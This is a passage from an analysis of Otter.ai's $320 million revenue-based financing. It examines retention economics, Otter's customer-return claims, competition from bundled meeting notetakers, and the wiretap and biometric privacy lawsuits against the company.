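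When retention is lower, Otter has to win more new revenue from its marketing to reach the minimum. At 66% retention, each $100 million it spends must bring in $67 million in new yearly revenue, and at 50% it must bring in $88 million. Suppose a salesperson costs Otter $400,000 a year (an invented figure), including commission, travel and the advertising that finds prospects. At 85% retention, that person has to bring in $165,000 of new yearly revenue, so one $200,000 contract would be enough. At 66%, the minimum is $267,000, and the same contract would fall $67,000 short.

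Individual subscribers can cancel far more easily than organisations, so Otter is more likely to reach the higher retention figure if its enterprise sales succeed. If they fail, Otter could still find plenty of individuals to advertise to, but too many of them might cancel before the fund had earned its return.

Because Otter draws the money in stages, it can also stop after $80 million if the first year's customers prove too expensive to acquire, and it would then owe nothing on the remaining $240 million.

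### The $1.5 billion in customer returns

Customers who save a lot of time with Otter should be more willing to renew, which would help Otter repay the fund. Otter says it has generated more than $1.5 billion in returns for its customers. According to Sriram, Otter based this estimate partly on surveys in which paying users reported saving at least four hours a week. It also used a large asset manager's analysis, which put the return at $10 or more for every $1 spent.

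People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and surveys of current users leave out those who found it useless and cancelled. In a survey that Otter published before March 2025, 62% of professionals reported saving at least four hours a week, so more than a third reported less. Four hours is more than a fifth of the 18 hours a week that office workers spend in meetings on average, according to Otter. Someone who used to write up every meeting by hand might save that much, as might someone who now reads the summary and skips the meeting.

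The asset manager's result may be sound but of little use to other customers. Its staff are probably well paid, which makes each hour saved worth more. Saving the same amount of time would be worth much less at a school or a charity.

Otter made a smaller claim in October 2025, when *Having Generated $1 Billion+ Annual ROI for Customers* said that the average enterprise customer saves the work of one full-time employee for every 20 users. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is two hours per user per week, half of what the surveys found. The customers calculated the figure themselves. It may be more accurate than the surveys, since companies have more reason than individuals to check what they get for their money, though Otter presumably heard most from satisfied customers.

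The October figures don't fit together very well either. Otter valued a full-time job at $125,000 a year, so saving one job in 20 would be worth $6,250 a year per user. At a return of 10 to 1, each user would cost $625 a year, or $52 a month. The Business plan costs $20 a month, which would make the return 26 to 1. Enterprise customers may pay more than that, or they may have included the cost of training staff. More likely, the 10 to 1 return and the one job in 20 come from different calculations.

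Otter doesn't seem to have reached its total by multiplying hours saved by the number of users. If 750,000 paying customers each saved two hours a week, the time would be worth about $4.7 billion a year at the hourly rate Otter uses, and four hours a week would be worth $9.4 billion. Both figures are far more than Otter claims.

A simpler explanation is that Otter multiplied its $100 million in revenue by ten, which gives exactly the $1 billion it claimed in October 2025. This is an inference, since Otter has not published its calculation. If it is right, the total adds no evidence beyond the 10 to 1 ratio and would rise with Otter's sales even if new customers saved no time.

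By the same reasoning, the $1.5 billion Otter was already claiming in April 2026 would correspond to revenue of $150 million, about 50% more than a year earlier. Applying Asplund's 3% and the average payment of $133 to 40 million users gives a similar figure, $160 million. Neither figure is strong evidence of Otter's current revenue, because the first depends on a guess about Otter's method and the second assumes that recent users are as likely to pay as earlier ones.

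The $1.5 billion could also be a running total, because Otter called the $1 billion "annual" in its October 2025 headline but later dropped the word. In that case the multiplication by ten doesn't work, because it would imply that Otter had collected only $150 million in its entire history, and the true amount is almost certainly higher.

If Otter's revenue was about $150 million by October 2026, the $320 million looks more manageable. The $99 million in first-year payments would be two-thirds of revenue instead of nearly all of it, and in the staged example Otter would start with 50% more revenue from existing customers.

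Otter can be worth its price even if it saves people far less than four hours a week. An employee who costs $125,000 a year costs about $60 an hour, so a $20 plan pays for itself if it saves 20 minutes a month. That may be enough for someone buying their own subscription. A finance department considering a $200,000 contract is likely to ask how the saved time will cut costs or raise revenue, because a company can't cut one job when 20 people each have two spare hours. The company could find out by giving Otter to half of its sales team for a few months and comparing how many customers each half handles.

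Renewals would be better evidence than any of these estimates, because a customer who really gets back $10 for every $1 has little reason to cancel. If dollar retention were 100%, the first-year payments needed on the full $320 million at 16% would fall from $99 million to $51 million. Otter has cited its customers' returns in at least four announcements since October 2025, but it has not published a retention rate.

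## Competitors and recording lawsuits that could reduce Otter's revenue

Many of the organisations Otter wants to sign already have a notetaker, because Zoom, Microsoft and Google sell meeting software that can transcribe and summarise calls. Dina also named two specialist competitors, Fireflies and Granola. OpenAI added a recording function to ChatGPT in June 2025. The table gives American list prices from 2025, some of which may have changed.

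| Product | Price per user per month | Where it takes notes |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom AI Companion | Included in paid Zoom plans | Zoom, with Teams and Google Meet announced in September 2025 |
| Microsoft Teams | $10 (Teams Premium) or $30 (Copilot), on top of Microsoft 365 | Teams |
| Google Meet | Included in Google's $14 Business Standard office plan | Google Meet |
| Fireflies | $10 or $19 | Zoom, Teams, Google Meet and others |
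| Granola | $14 | Any call on the user's computer |
| ChatGPT | Included in paid plans | Any call on a Mac |
| Otter | $8.33 or $20 | Zoom, Teams and Google Meet |

Otter's paid plans are hard to sell against the meeting notes that Google includes in its office software. Until January 2025, Google charged businesses at least $20 per user a month for its Gemini AI assistant. It then added Gemini, including the meeting notes, to its ordinary office plans and raised the price of Business Standard from $12 to $14 per user a month. A company with 500 employees on that plan pays $12,000 a year more than before, whether or not anyone uses the notes. Otter's Business plan would cost that company $120,000 a year. Otter may well take better notes, but it has to persuade the company that the improvement is worth that much.

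The company has also already approved Google as a supplier. Buying Otter means another contract and another security review.

Microsoft puts less pressure on Otter's price because Copilot costs more. But Copilot also drafts documents and emails, so a company that bought it for those gets meeting notes at no extra cost. Superhuman now owns the notetaker Fathom and could bundle it with Grammarly in the same way.

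Bundling threatens renewals as well as new sales. A finance department looking for savings will notice that the company pays for two products that summarise meetings, and Otter is easier to cancel than the one that comes with the company's email.

### Otter's answer to the bundled notetakers

Otter's best advantage over the meeting platforms' own note-takers is that it works on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet and keeps every conversation in one searchable record. This matters most to people who often meet with people outside their company. A salesperson whose company uses Google Meet may have to join one customer's call on Zoom and another's on Teams, and Google Meet's note-taker would cover neither. The advantage is much smaller for a company that holds nearly all its meetings on Teams.

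Otter's ability to work across platforms gives it more of an advantage over Google and Microsoft than over its other competitors. Fireflies also joins calls on several platforms. Granola works on any platform because it captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's legal alert *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). ChatGPT's recorder works in a similar way. If Zoom's assistant works reasonably well on Teams and Google Meet calls, Otter loses part of its advantage over Zoom too.

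The searchable record is harder to copy. A team with three years of customer calls in Otter would lose easy access to them by switching, so it has a reason to renew even if a rival is cheaper. But a new customer starts with an empty record, so the record does little to help Otter win contracts. It also offers the least protection at the first renewal, which matters a great deal to the fund.

Otter could also cut its price, but that would be expensive. If a $20 subscription costs $5 a month to serve, in line with the 75% gross margin used earlier, Otter keeps $15. Matching Granola's $14 price would reduce that to $9, and Otter would need 67% more customers to earn the same gross profit. Unless the lower price made customers that much easier to win, Otter would take longer to repay the fund.

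Investors have kept putting money into products like these. Granola raised $43 million in May 2025. Fireflies reached a valuation of more than $1 billion the next month, but in a sale of existing shares, which gave the company no new cash. Wispr, whose software turns dictation into polished text, raised $30 million in June 2025 and another $25 million that November. Wispr doesn't compete with Otter directly, but investors evidently expect people to do more office work by speaking.

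Whether or not their products are good, Otter's rivals can use this funding to advertise to the same office workers and hire from the same pool of salespeople, which raises what Otter has to pay for both. Otter's $320 million is more than three times what Granola and Wispr raised in those rounds, so General Catalyst's money may also be raising advertising prices and sales salaries.

### Recording people who never signed up

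Otter records everyone on a call, though usually only the Otter user has agreed to the company's terms. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, and most states have the same rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists nine states that require everyone's consent: California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington.

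About a third of Americans live in those nine states, so a call between four randomly chosen Americans has about an 80% chance of including at least one person who lives there. The true figure for office meetings is probably lower, because colleagues often live near each other. Which state's law applies when a call crosses state lines is also unclear. Many states look at where the recording took place, but California has applied its rule to recordings made elsewhere that disadvantage Californians. A company with staff or customers across the country can't safely rely on one employee's consent.

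Section 632 of the Invasion of Privacy Act, California's main recording statute, forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. Section 631 forbids learning the contents of a communication in transit without that consent, so a notetaker that transcribes a call could violate it even if it never saves the audio.

Courts disagree about whether a company like Otter counts as a separate listener. Some judges see transcription software as a tool that belongs to the person using it, like a tape recorder, whose manufacturer does not hear the call. Others treat the supplier as an eavesdropper if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never does. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a ruling of the second kind against Invoca, whose software analyses business phone calls, although the plaintiffs in that case also alleged that Invoca did use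 the data.

### The case against Otter

On 15 August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter in the federal court for Northern California over a Zoom call that another participant had transcribed with Otter that February. Brewer has never had an Otter account, and his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), seeks to represent other non-customers whose conversations Otter captured. The proposed national group goes back to August 2023 and the Californian one to August 2021.

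According to Brewer, Otter asks the meeting's host for permission only if the host is not an Otter user. If the host has connected Otter to the meeting software, the notetaker can join without anyone on the call agreeing. Otter can email the participants beforehand, but that setting is off by default. During the call, only the host can turn the notetaker off. Brewer contrasts this with Read.ai, a competitor that lets any participant stop the recording.

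His other main objection is to how Otter uses the recordings. According to the privacy policy he quotes, Otter trains its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which may contain personal information. Otter doesn't publicly explain how it removes people's identities. The complaint cites research in which an attack on a model trained on de-identified medical notes could still reveal which notes were in its training data. This is some evidence that de-identification can fail, but it doesn't show that Otter's did.

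In the policy, Otter also asks users to make sure they have permission from colleagues, friends and anyone else they record. Brewer argues that Otter can't transfer its own legal duty to its customers. Most users have probably never read the clause or asked their colleagues for permission before recording a meeting.

Jasper and Michael Walker sued soon afterwards, accusing Otter of collecting voiceprints, measurements that identify a person by voice, without the written consent that Illinois requires. Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025) reported that they want to represent everyone whose voiceprint Otter collected in Illinois over five years. A judge combined the cases in October 2025 into *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, which now covers four suits.

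The combined complaint goes further than Brewer's by alleging that Otter takes screenshots of meetings and uses voiceprints to recognise the same speaker across meetings, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs also challenge Otter's promise to keep data only "as long as necessary". Otter keeps data partly to train AI, which has no obvious end, so they argue that Otter can keep the recordings indefinitely.

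### Otter's defence and the August 2026 ruling

Otter answered that, much like a tape recorder, it only provides a service for the account holder or host. It also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no real injury. In an April brief, it wrote that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged disclosing "private or sensitive information" (quoted in MLex, *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims*, 2026). At a hearing on 3 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" that the plaintiffs had no right to sue (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026).

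Ten days later she let the most important claims go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter keeps conversations and uses them to develop its models. They could therefore argue that Otter was a third party to the call, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains.

She dismissed the claims that Otter had broken into participants' computers, because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of loss the relevant laws require. She allowed invasion of privacy claims only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, because the others had called their conversations "sensitive" without giving enough detail. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reported that she allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, so some of the dismissed claims may return.

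| Law | What the plaintiffs allege | Damages the law allows | Ruling in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Otter intercepted calls | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more | Goes ahead |
| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Otter recorded or listened without everyone's consent | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual loss if that is more | Core claims go ahead |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Otter took voiceprints without written consent | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Goes ahead |
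| Federal and Californian computer-access laws | Otter accessed participants' computers | Mainly actual losses | Dismissed |

The judge decided only that the accusations against Otter, if true, could amount to a violation. She has not decided whether Otter broke any law, and the company can still dispute the facts. Some commentary has overstated the ruling. In *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, told them the court had held that a notetaker company can be a liable eavesdropper. O'Connell later acknowledges that the order is "not a verdict".

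The federal claim looks like the weakest of those that survived. Because one person's consent is normally enough, the plaintiffs have to show that Otter recorded the calls to commit a crime or some other legal wrong. The federal appeals court that covers California requires that wrong to go beyond the recording itself. The day before the ruling, Barnes & Thornburg called this requirement a significant hurdle for a similar suit against Granola. Brewer argues that Otter recorded people to take their speech and profit from it. Judge Lee found that theory plausible, but in January a federal judge in Illinois had dismissed a federal wiretap claim against the phone company RingCentral and one of its customers, as Holland & Knight reported.

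If the federal claim fails, Otter would mostly face claims from people in California and Illinois. The case would then be much smaller, but still large for a company of Otter's size.

### What a loss or a settlement could cost

At California's $5,000 per violation, 64,000 violations would total $320 million, the amount of General Catalyst's financing. Otter has transcribed more than a billion meetings, so it has almost certainly recorded far more than 64,000 Californians who had no account.

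Otter is very unlikely to pay anything like that. The court would first have to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, and Otter can argue that their situations differ too much. Some people saw the notetaker in the list of participants and kept talking, which might count as consent. Others may have joined by phone and seen nothing. Judges can also decline to award the federal damages, and plaintiffs' lawyers have reason to accept a settlement Otter can afford, since they could collect little or nothing if it went bankrupt.

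A settlement is more likely than a judgment for the full amount. Zoom paid $85 million in 2021 to settle a class action over its privacy practices, but the claims were different and Zoom was many times Otter's size. A hypothetical $30 million settlement would use three-fifths of the $50 million that Otter had left for everything else in the first year of the staged repayment example, though insurance might cover part of the settlement.

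The fund would not necessarily lose anything from such a payment. If Otter's contract resembles Lemonade's, the fund collects from what new customers pay, and a settlement doesn't change that. But Otter would have less money for engineers and for its own share of the marketing budget. The fund would be at risk only if the payment were large enough to stop Otter from serving its customers.

A court order could do more lasting damage. Brewer wants Otter to destroy whatever it obtained unlawfully. If that included transcripts in customers' accounts, Otter would have to delete parts of the searchable record that gives those customers a reason to stay. Removing the recordings from its speech models would be even harder. Granola has told its users that it can't extract data from a model after training.

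### What Otter might have to change

Otter could reduce its legal risk by letting anyone on a call refuse to be recorded. Some notetakers already do this, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. However, users could then no longer count on having notes, and some may stop paying. If a user met seven other people and each had a one in 50 chance of objecting, about 13% of such meetings would go unrecorded.

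It would also affect the free advertising Otter has relied on. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg already advise companies to stop Otter from spreading from one employee's calendar to the next. Otter would have to use advertising or salespeople to win the customers it no longer gains this way. But an email asking for consent would still put Otter's name in front of every participant, so the loss may be modest.

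Otter could instead stop training its models on customers' conversations. That would weaken the argument that it listens for its own benefit, but in courts that consider what a supplier could do with the data, Otter would also have to give up its right to use it. Otter would lose a hard-to-replace supply of real meetings with accents, bad microphones and people interrupting each other, though it could still train on recordings from people who have expressly agreed.

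Otter's desktop app may weaken its legal position. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg consider Granola's case weaker than Otter's because Otter at least sends a visible notetaker into the meeting, while Granola has advertised that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". When Otter's desktop app records without adding a participant, Otter can't argue that everyone could see the notetaker.

### How the lawsuits affect company contracts

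The most likely harm to repayment is that large organisations take longer to sign contracts with Otter. Corporate lawyers have to approve a $200,000 contract, and in June 2026 PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* cited a New York Times report that they had begun removing AI notetakers from meetings before the meetings started.

Bloomberg Government noted that a company may itself be liable under California law if the supplier of its notetaker can exploit the recordings. Transcribing every meeting also creates many new documents that the company might have to hand over if it is sued, and offhand remarks in them could become evidence. A careful lawyer might therefore agree to Otter only for sales calls, or insist that Otter pay for any claims that arise from its recordings.

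Even a delay in winning contracts would cost Otter money. If the fund had advanced $80 million at 16% a year and the resulting contracts came six months late, Otter would owe about $6 million more and would have to keep paying the salespeople in the meantime.

Otter can use the lawsuits as one argument for its Enterprise plan, which lets a company require that participants be notified before every meeting. Employees on their own accounts may never turn that notification on. A company lawyer who trusts Otter with the data might prefer a contract with that setting to a ban that employees ignore.

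Otter's specialist competitors also face lawsuits, so switching to one wouldn't remove the problem. Granola has faced a suit in the same court since July 2026, and Fireflies faces suits in Illinois and California. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the Granola complaint alleges the company uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans, and that the other people on a call have no way to opt out.

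Google has done better in court so far. In *Thele v. Google*, users accused it of turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without their consent. The court dismissed the complaint in July because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, and because they could turn the features off themselves, whereas Brewer could not turn off the notetaker that recorded him. The Google plaintiffs have since filed a new version, so Google may yet face the same claims. Until then, a cautious legal department has one more reason to use the notetaker included with its meeting software instead of paying for Otter.
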